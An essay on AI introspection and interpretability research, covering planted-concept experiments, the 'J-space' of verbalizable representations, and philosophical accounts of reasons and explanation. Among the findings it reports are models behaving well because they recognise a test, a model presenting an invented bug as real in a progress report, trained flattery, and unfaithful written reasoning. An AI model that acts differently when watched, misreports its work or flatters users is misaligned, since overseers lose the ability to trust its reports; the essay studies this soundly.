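In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that two large open models could often detect that something was unusual without identifying it. Their most common wrong guess was "apple", whatever the actual concept was. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because the models detected a real event and then made up its content.

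*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection in Google's Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights. Some features respond to a wide range of disturbances and switch off other features that otherwise make the model answer no. The parts that name the concept are mostly different and come later in the network. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in its activity that produces refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected and correctly named the concept on 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

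The base version of Gemma generated reports of noticing a thought on about 40% of trials, both when a thought was present and when none was. The ability to distinguish the two cases therefore depended on later training, and the researchers found that training on pairs of better and worse answers could produce it.

A model's reports about its internal states also depend heavily on what it reads beforehand. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts earlier in a conversation with a Qwen model. The model almost always denied this, although its middle layers contained clear signs of the injection. When it first read a document arguing that AI introspection was possible, the rate at which it detected planted concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false claims rose by only 0.6%. Its choices among nine concepts then carried 1.05 bits of information about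 the right one, compared with log₂(9) = 3.17 bits for perfect identification. The model therefore had some ability to identify the concept but was far from reliable.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a harder objection. It accepts that models detect injections but questions whether this involves any representation of their own states. Someone who hears a wrong note in a tune may say "I noticed something" without having examined her own mind. A model might likewise react to an irregularity in its activity and report it. Lindsey agrees that true introspection would require the model to represent the thought *as* its own, and he gives only indirect evidence that it does.

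Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question about reasons. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in the model's internal activity just before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on that internal activity, not just on how odd the text looked. This is a small piece of real self-knowledge, though it could be fooled, since Lindsey had planted the intention the model reported.

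### The words a model is ready to say

Much of a network's activity may be of no use to it in answering questions about itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part that is. They measured how a small change in the activity at one layer alters the activity at the final layer, where the network chooses its words, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

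J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(layer, t) is the list of numbers for token t at a given layer, and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer for that token or a later one. With J, researchers could turn the activity at any layer into a ranked list of words the model was disposed to say, now or later. Averaging over many texts leaves out effects specific to one context.

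Only about 25 of these word directions were active at a typical moment, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space. In their experiments, it influenced the model's reports far more than its size would suggest. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the answer, and when they replaced it with "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. They then split the full pattern for each concept into a J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. Swapping the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so on 5%.

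On questions with an unspoken middle step, the model often reasoned with the same J-space concepts that it could have reported. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it had "spider" in the J-space, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

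Gurnee and colleagues' most useful result on the question of reasons came from asking a model to continue a passage whose lines were all about the same length. The model broke its lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking the number of characters. But no number appeared in the J-space, and a swap that would have replaced any number in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46. This time the number did appear in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

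While the model was continuing the text, its behavior fit a fact about line length, much as a termite's behavior fits facts about mounds. But when a question required it, the model could also put that fact into a form it could report and reason with, which a termite can't do, as far as anyone knows.

This may also explain part of Claude's mistake about 36 + 59. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in order in the J-space. Perhaps a model can report the results of its steps but not how it reached them, just as a person can know that 6 and 9 make 15 without being able to say how she knows. This is a guess, because different models did the two calculations, and a model with "21" ready to say might still describe its method incorrectly.

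### Fame in the brain

Dennett thought that the brain has no stage on which thoughts appear before an inner audience. Many contents are active at once and compete for influence over speech, memory and later behaviour. A content becomes conscious by winning enough of this influence, which Dennett compared to becoming famous. He insisted that having this influence *is* being conscious, and does not cause some further event.

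The J-space resembles this in one important way, because a single content in it can influence several different processes. Gurnee and colleagues took questions about France, such as its capital, language and continent, and replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space in the same way each time. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers made it twice as strong.

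The J-space also differs from fame in Dennett's sense. Fame takes time to build up and shows in what happens afterwards. Activity in a language model passes through the layers once for each token, without the loops that keep a thought going in a brain, although later tokens can draw on earlier ones. The researchers also found the J-space by looking for words, so a content with wide influence but no one-word name could be missing from it. Dennett's idea does not require a famous content to be easy to name.

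Gurnee and colleagues designed their tests around global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information within a mind. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a version of the theory, wrote a commentary on the findings. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. Dehaene and Naccache had discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress, and the company's researchers changed their report partly in response to the two men's questions.

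Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves experience. Dennett would have thought that a full description of a content's influence left nothing to explain, and Nagel would disagree. But having a reason in Dennett's sense seems to require only that the reason be available for speech, inference and criticism. A supporter of Nagel could accept that the J-space makes some contents available in this way and deny that having them feels like anything.

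### Whether written reasoning does the work

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may be a record of how they reached the answer, or a justification for an answer they reached by other means.

IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a case in which researchers gave Claude a difficult math problem with a wrong hint. Claude wrote a convincing step-by-step derivation of the wrong result. Someone who read only the derivation would not have known how much the hint had influenced it.

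Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active words in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 worked on school mathematics problems. This hurt its performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. They suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space. If so, the written steps were part of the calculation, as they are for someone doing long division on paper. The result is an average over many problems, so it doesn't show that every step mattered.

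A more direct test is to change one written step and let the model continue. If it wrote "21 × 2 = 42" and a researcher changes the 42 to 44, a model that uses the line should end up with a different total, unless it notices the error. If it reaches the original total without comment, it probably wasn't relying on that line.

Even when a model's stated reasoning affects what it does, that reasoning can leave out a consideration that matters. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space, a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test without mentioning it in its output. When they removed these words, the model sometimes behaved badly in ways it hadn't before. Its good behaviour was therefore partly caused by recognising that it was being tested.

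### Giving and asking for reasons

Some philosophers think all these experiments examine the wrong thing. Wilfrid Sellars held that when we say someone knows something, we are placing them in what he called "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing what is happening inside them. He recognised that behaviour can fit a pattern that nobody has in mind. His example was bees, which make the moves of their dance because the whole dance is useful to the hive, although no bee intends the whole. This is close to a free-floating rationale, but Sellars thought that knowing something took more.

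Robert Brandom developed the idea with the example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things, perhaps as reliably as a person would. But a person who says that a ball is red is committed to the ball being coloured and not green. Other people can ask what entitles her to the claim, and she may have to withdraw it if the light turns out to be red. The parrot has no idea that anything follows from its squawk. For Brandom, understanding a claim means being able to work out such commitments, in a practice where speakers keep track of their own and each other's.

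On this view, Claude's false explanation that it added by carrying is weaker evidence against its understanding of addition. Carrying is a good justification for 95, and understanding depends on whether the model can defend that justification, apply it to another sum and say when no carrying is needed. The explanation was still a false answer to a question about how the model got its result, and a good participant would withdraw it after seeing the researchers' evidence.

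Suppose a model claims that 91 is prime and concludes that 91 chairs can't be arranged in several equal rows of more than one chair. A user points out that 7 × 13 = 91. The model withdraws both the claim and the conclusion about the chairs, but still maintains that 97 is prime. It has done what Brandom's account asks of someone who meets a good objection. It learned to do this from examples and correction, but so do children. Brandom doesn't require any particular feeling or mechanism behind the moves, so the fact that the model is a network that predicts tokens is no objection.

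Some philosophers require even less. Beckmann and Queloz report the view that a concept can be correctly or incorrectly applied as long as other people are in a position to assess its use, and they think language models plausibly meet this condition. The condition seems too weak, because people can assess thermometers too. A thermometer that reads 40 degrees in the snow is wrong, but it plays no part in assessing the reading.

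The case against the model is that withdrawing a claim is easy to imitate. Some chatbots accept almost any objection, as ChatGPT did in 2023 with the puzzle about three events. The test therefore has to include bad objections that the model must reject, such as the suggestion that 97 isn't prime because it ends in 7.

Commitments also last, but a model may say again that 91 is prime when the user starts a new conversation, because the correction did not change its weights. A person who forgot the correction every morning would be hard to argue with, though we might still say that she understood it each time. Models that keep notes between conversations can carry a correction forward, so this objection applies only to some systems.

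The remaining objection is about responsibility. People who make claims can lose credibility or have to make amends, and Dennett doubted that a robot with a backup copy had enough to lose to sign a contract. If taking part in giving and asking for reasons requires being answerable in this way, a machine cannot qualify just by arguing well. This objection is persuasive for promises and court testimony, but less so for arithmetic. A pupil who can tell a good objection from a bad one and work out the consequences seems to understand factors, even if nothing happens to her when she is wrong.

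### Evidence on Dennett's missing conditions

Dennett said that the machines of 2019 lacked goals of their own, self-criticism, reflection and the ability to be moved by reasons. The planted-concept experiments bear most directly on reflection. They are strong evidence that models have some access to their inner states, but mostly to whether something unusual is present, which is far less than the open-ended self-examination Dennett had in mind. None of these experiments was designed to test whether a model's goals are its own.

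Gurnee and colleagues found possible signs of self-criticism in the J-space when they asked models to copy a sentence while *not* thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. As the trained model copied the sentence, "damn" and words such as "fail" appeared in its J-space on more than 80% of trials, compared with 30% or fewer in the base model. These words might mean that the model had noticed its own failure, but the researchers acknowledge that the instruction alone might have prompted them.

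The best evidence on whether a model can be moved by reasons comes from a training experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during thousands of tasks with questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it to answer with a thoughtful appeal to principles. They trained it only on these answers, not on the tasks themselves. They then placed it in a scenario where it had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, and asked it for a progress report without mentioning honesty. On a scale from 0 for a full confession to 1 for presenting the fake bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. When they removed words connected with ethics and reflection from its J-space, the score rose back to 0.22.

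So reasons that the model had learned to give when asked came to influence what it did when nobody asked. The principles it could state were among the causes of its behaviour, whereas the carrying method it could state was not among the causes of its answer to 36 + 59. A sceptic can say that the training merely made a few ethical words more active, and that this nudged the model towards confession as a poster about honesty might nudge a person. To answer that, researchers would have to vary the reasons. They could test the trained model where the same words come up but honesty requires no confession, for example because the user had asked for a fake bug to test her colleagues. A model that grasped the reason would tell her that this was the fake bug she had asked for, and would not apologise.

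## What counts as an explanation of machine behaviour

Suppose the model does tell the user that this is the fake bug she asked for. A natural explanation is that it understood what she wanted. An engineer with a complete record of the network's activity might object that the weights and the input produced every word of the reply, so "understood" adds nothing. The philosopher W. V. Quine had a similar doubt about explanations of what people do. Dennett (1988) recalled in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* that Quine accepted that daily life is practically impossible without talk of beliefs and desires, but called such talk an "essentially dramatic idiom" that no one could easily turn into science.

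### Three levels and a what-if test

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers how physical parts carry out those steps.

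Marr illustrated his three levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. Addition is the right operation because a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, and neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles instead of one should change the total. At the algorithmic level, one register may add decimal digits and carry, while another works in binary. At the implementation level, one may use cogwheels and another transistors.

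The network that learned to add on a dial with 113 positions fits this scheme well. It adds, it does so by trigonometry, and its weights carry out the trigonometry. The researchers who studied it had all its weights from the start, but they still had to work out the method.

A system can perform the right computation without knowing why it is right. A cash register adds prices because customers would object to paying more when their goods are split into two piles, but nothing in the register represents that fact. The reason for adding is therefore what Dennett calls a free-floating rationale. Saying that a system *understood* something claims more than Marr's computational level requires.

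Marr's scheme classifies explanations but doesn't provide a test for whether one succeeds. Woodward argues that explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if conditions had been different. For example, an empty tank explains why a car failed to start if the car would have started with fuel. The car's colour is also a fact about it, but it doesn't explain the failure, because repainting the car would have made no difference.

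On this view, more detail does not always make a better explanation. Philosophers often give the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was scarlet" is true but misleading, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson card too. "Because the card was red" leaves out the exact shade but better indicates when the pigeon would not have pecked.

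### The two black boxes

Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, made a similar point about meaning. He imagined two boxes joined by a copper wire. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing *a* makes the red light flash and pressing *b* makes the green one flash. Scientists try this billions of times and then tap the wire. They find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 ons and offs.

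The scientists open box B and find an ordinary computer with a huge program. They can trace any string through billions of operations to the light it turns on, and nothing mysterious happens. If they change one bit of a string, the amber light nearly always flashes. But they can't say what the red strings have in common, and they can't tell which light a new string will turn on without running it through box B or simulating the process by hand.

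The builders, Al and Bo, then explain how the boxes work. Each spent years giving a computer facts about the world and a program for drawing conclusions from them. When someone presses *a*, box A picks something it has stored or inferred as true and sends it as an English sentence. When someone presses *b*, it sends a falsehood. Box B translates the sentence into its own code, checks it against its own facts, and flashes red for true, green for false, or amber if the string is not a proper English sentence. Anyone who knows this can write a string that makes box B flash red, such as "Houses are bigger than peanuts", or green, such as "New York is the capital of Spain".

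The scientists in Dennett's thought experiment had a complete causal account of every flash but still didn't know why all the strings from button *a* had the same effect. Dennett accepts that some enormous description of bit patterns would pick out exactly the strings that make the red light flash. But he thinks nobody could use it to produce new ones, and that there is no practical substitute for saying what the strings mean.

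Knowing what a string means can also lead to better predictions. Philosophers in the story find a string that means "box B has received this sentence fewer than 101 times". The string turns on the red light the first hundred times it is sent and the green light every time after that. The scientists had found that a given string always produced the same colour, so they would have predicted red on the 101st try, while anyone who could read the sentence would have predicted green.

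Woodward's standard also helps correct the builders' explanation. If Spain moved its capital to New York, box B would keep flashing green at the sentence about New York until somebody updated its facts. If somebody changed the stored fact while Spain's capital stayed the same, the light would turn red. So the colour depends on what box B has stored, not directly on what is true. Dennett considers a definition like this, on which a red string is a fairly short English expression of something box B "believes". The definition still mentions meaning, because box B stores its facts in a different code, and they share only their content with the English sentences.

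Some philosophers in the story say that the strings have only imitation meaning. Al and Bo ask whether these philosophers would say the same if the boxes had held two men playing the trick by hand. Dennett argues that Bo's brain is a physical mechanism too, so a physical description of the strings that made Bo switch on the red light would be just as unreadable.

Searle could accept this and still say that Bo would understand the sentences but box B doesn't. The story is a strong argument that an explanation may have to mention what a message means. It is much weaker evidence that box B understands anything, because box B only sorts the sentences.

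### The program that brought its queen out early

Box B stores its facts as separate items, but another of Dennett's examples does not. The designer of a chess program once criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that the rival program contained nothing like the statement "I should get my queen out early".

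Fodor thought that a useful prediction was not enough to show that a system has a belief. The system must have an inner representation with the belief's content, and the belief must affect behaviour through that representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, philosophers often use "belief box" as a metaphor for whatever computational role makes an inner sentence a belief, such as combining with desires to produce commands for action. The chess program has no sentence about getting its queen out early in its belief box. Fodor allowed that a system can follow rules it does not represent, but he thought that it must represent the thoughts on which it acts.

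Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked how the designer's remark could be true if the program never represents such an aim. He described several possibilities:

- The program considers its weaker pieces first and turns to the queen only if none of their moves scores well. Its scoring rewards aggression, which weaker pieces can rarely manage early in the game, so the queen soon gets her turn.
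- The program has poor tactics for controlling the centre. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights.
- The code contains an instruction to bring the queen out early. The program carries it out but has no representation of it to reason about.

If a chess program brings its queen out early because of poor tactics, Cummins says, early queen deployment is really the opponent's goal. If the program is following an instruction, the programmer believed that the queen should come out early, but the program merely executes the rule, much as a rubber band executes the rule of stretching when pulled. Cummins thinks a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand comes much closer to meeting these conditions than the instruction does.

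We can tell these programs apart by asking what each would do in other circumstances. The program with poor tactics would probably keep its queen back against a beginner who never threatens the knights. Reducing the reward for aggression would fix the program that scores moves badly but not the one with the instruction. A program that really thought it should bring out its queen would do so against beginners too, and if it could learn, it might change its mind after enough defeats. So "it thinks it should" was useful for playing against the program but a poor guide to repairing it. Dennett was right that the remark described a real pattern, but "thinks" suggests predictions about other circumstances that the pattern doesn't support.

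### Looking for beliefs and goals inside networks

Researchers can look inside a network, whereas Fodor couldn't open a brain to look for the inner items he required. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposed searching networks for *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. Believing it, wanting it and supposing it for the sake of argument are different attitudes to the same proposition.

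Finding the concepts a system represents is not enough to explain its behaviour. Features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if researchers know that it represents a war breaking out, they still need to know whether it believes a war has started or has the goal of starting one.

Chalmers's long-term aim is what he calls *thought logging*, in which a second system would use the computational facts about an AI system to list its attitudes as they changed. In his example, the log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A better log would also record which attitudes led to which, so that a reader could see the system's reasons. In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis posed a similar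 problem when he asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man named Karl could work out what Karl believed and wanted. Researchers can get nearly all the computational facts about a network, although nobody can get all the physical facts about a person.

Existing methods are still far from a thought log. One team found activity in the language model GPT-J that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they edited the relevant layer, the model completed the sentence with "Rome", and its advice for people who wanted to see the tower was to fly to Rome, as we would expect if a belief had changed. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had changed something narrower than a belief.

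Another team could tell that a network represented the fact that Greg lives in Italy by detecting the name, the country and a link between them, but only for kinds of fact the team had chosen beforehand. Sparse autoencoders, the networks that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, don't require choosing in advance what to look for, but they mostly find concepts rather than whole facts. Chalmers thinks it is not obvious how to extend any of these methods to goals.

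Unlike Fodor, Chalmers does not require the system to contain inner sentences. He also suggests using "generalised" attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can have the goal that the room be at 70 degrees. Researchers could look for such goals without first deciding whether machines have minds, but finding one would not show that a machine understands anything, since a thermostat can have a goal in this sense without understanding anything.

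Chalmers also answers the engineer who thinks the algorithm explains everything. He accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better than one based on beliefs and goals. But he says it may be too hard for people to follow, may miss generalisations, and does not show why the system acted. The engineer can reply that the algorithm *is* why the system acted. The complaint about missed generalisations is harder to answer, because the scientists with the black boxes had traced every step and still missed one.

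### "It only predicts the next word"

A popular version of the engineer's objection is that language models only predict the next word. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) called next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what these models do. He also thought it noteworthy that prediction was enough to solve reasoning problems the models had not seen. Inferring that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

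In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why anyone who says that a model only predicts tokens stops there. A model also does arithmetic, so one could say that it only does arithmetic. People don't usually say this, because "it predicts words" explains more. The same reasoning supports going beyond word prediction when another description explains more still. If one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both predict words, so word prediction doesn't explain why only one of them can tell you how to whisk an egg.

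The training texts explain how the two models came to differ. But to predict the baking model's output about a recipe that appears in none of those texts, we need to know what the model learned from them.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer, because its makers developed it for that purpose and don't seem to have reworked the basic product since. They think language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers go on to train them to answer questions and give advice.

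This is a good argument about what the models are for. But a base model might still be able to reason even though its developers trained it only to predict text, just as WD-40 lubricates whatever its official function is.

### Why training kept a behaviour and what the system represents

Grzankowski and colleagues support their comparison with biology by pointing to a formal similarity between evolution and learning by reward. One equation can describe both how common a type becomes in a population and how often a simple learner repeats a response:

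new share = old share × success of this type ÷ average success

If two types start with equal shares and one is twice as successful as the other, the more successful type's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 4/5, then to 8/9. The types could be two strains of bacteria or a learner's two responses. The rules used to train language models are more complicated, but they also strengthen whatever worked, and they can do so without representing why it worked.

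Training can therefore produce free-floating rationales. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers prefer answers that agree with them, and the model learns to flatter. Training reinforced flattery because raters liked it, but that doesn't tell us what the model represents when it flatters someone. It might represent that the user wants praise and aim to please her. Or any sign of a user's opinion might simply make agreement more likely, much as contact with an egg makes a cuckoo chick push.

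Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they connected with sycophancy, but as Chalmers points out, such a feature could be active whenever a model flatters someone, even if the model has no concept of flattery. A better test would involve a user who clearly values harsh criticism and is annoyed by praise. A model that aims to please would criticise her work, while one with a habit of flattery would go on praising it. The model should have to infer her preference from her earlier reactions, because if she stated it, the model might just be following an instruction.

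Confusing these two questions can lead to opposite mistakes. Some people conclude that because flattery earned high ratings in training, the model wants high ratings, even if nothing inside it represents ratings. Others conclude that because training already explains the flattery, the model cannot have any reason of its own. Natural selection helps explain why people like sweet food, but a father who buys a cake for his daughter's birthday still has his own reason for buying it.

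### What a good mechanistic explanation requires

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed that an explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of its mechanism should be about the network itself, not the larger product built around it. The explanation should also refer to things that exist in the network, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could be false.

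The explanation of how the clock network adds meets these conditions. "It answered well because it understood the question" doesn't, because it identifies no part of the network and traces no steps. It is therefore not a *mechanistic* explanation, though it could still be an explanation of another kind. A mechanistic explanation can also leave out something important. The scientists in Dennett's story did so even though they had traced real causes through real components and made correct predictions from them. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider qualities such as simplicity and the power to unify many cases, and the scientists' traces had little of either.

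*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), by Williams and colleagues, argues that researchers should work with philosophers to examine the concepts and explanatory strategies they take for granted. Representation is an obvious concept to examine, given the doubt about what the sycophancy feature represents.

Millière and Buckner explain that a circuit implements an algorithm if its states match the algorithm's variables, so that changing a state has the same effects as changing the matching variable. In real networks the match is usually rough, and some circuits are collections of rules of thumb with no simple summary. Millière and Buckner think even a rough match can be valuable if it predicts how the network will respond to new inputs and alterations.

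Dennett's *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* describes a 1978 debate in which Chomsky conceded that people might understand conversation using hundreds or thousands of makeshift gadgets, but said that psychology would then not be interesting. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky answered that psychology could turn out to be like engineering. Dennett agreed with Minsky, because an engineer can explain an improvised device by saying what its parts do and why its shortcuts work, without finding any deep law. On this view, the rules of thumb that some language models use for subtraction are a good explanation of their answers.

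### When talk of understanding earns its place

Explanations in terms of aims and knowledge already appear in serious work on AI. In an August 2026 incident report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explained the conduct of a group of AI agents mainly by what the agents were trying to find out.

Talk of understanding belongs in an explanation if it predicts new cases that lower-level accounts miss. A complete simulation of a network misses none, because a researcher can run it on any case and see what happens. But the scientists could run any string through box B and still not learn what the strings that turned on the red light had in common. Talk of understanding should be compared with lower-level accounts that people can use without running the system on the new case, such as an account of its training data, a known shortcut or a circuit that researchers have mapped.

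Suppose a coding assistant finds a program that looks for a name by searching a list from the beginning. It replaces this with a binary search, which checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats. Binary search is much faster but reliable only if the list is in order. One explanation is that the assistant understood the list was in alphabetical order. Another is that it reacted to the list's label, "sorted_names".

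A researcher could change the label to "names" and leave the list in order. An assistant that understood should still use binary search, but one that was reacting to the label probably wouldn't. She could then restore the label and delete the line that sorts the names. An assistant that understood would keep the slow search or sort the list first, while one that relied on the label would produce a program that misses names.

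The claim that the assistant understood that the list was in order also predicts its behaviour on tasks the shortcut doesn't cover. The assistant should take the first item, without searching, when asked for the alphabetically first name. It should also warn that the search may fail if somebody adds a line of code that puts new names at the end of the list. If these predictions are correct, a single claim covers cases that would otherwise need separate rules. Otherwise, the claim was only a loose description of how the assistant responded to a label.

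Researchers might later find an inner state that tracks whether the list is in order, and show that altering it changes all these responses together. They would then know how the assistant understood this fact about the list. This would not make the claim that it understood redundant, just as the claim that the clock network adds is still true and useful now that we know it uses trigonometry to do so.
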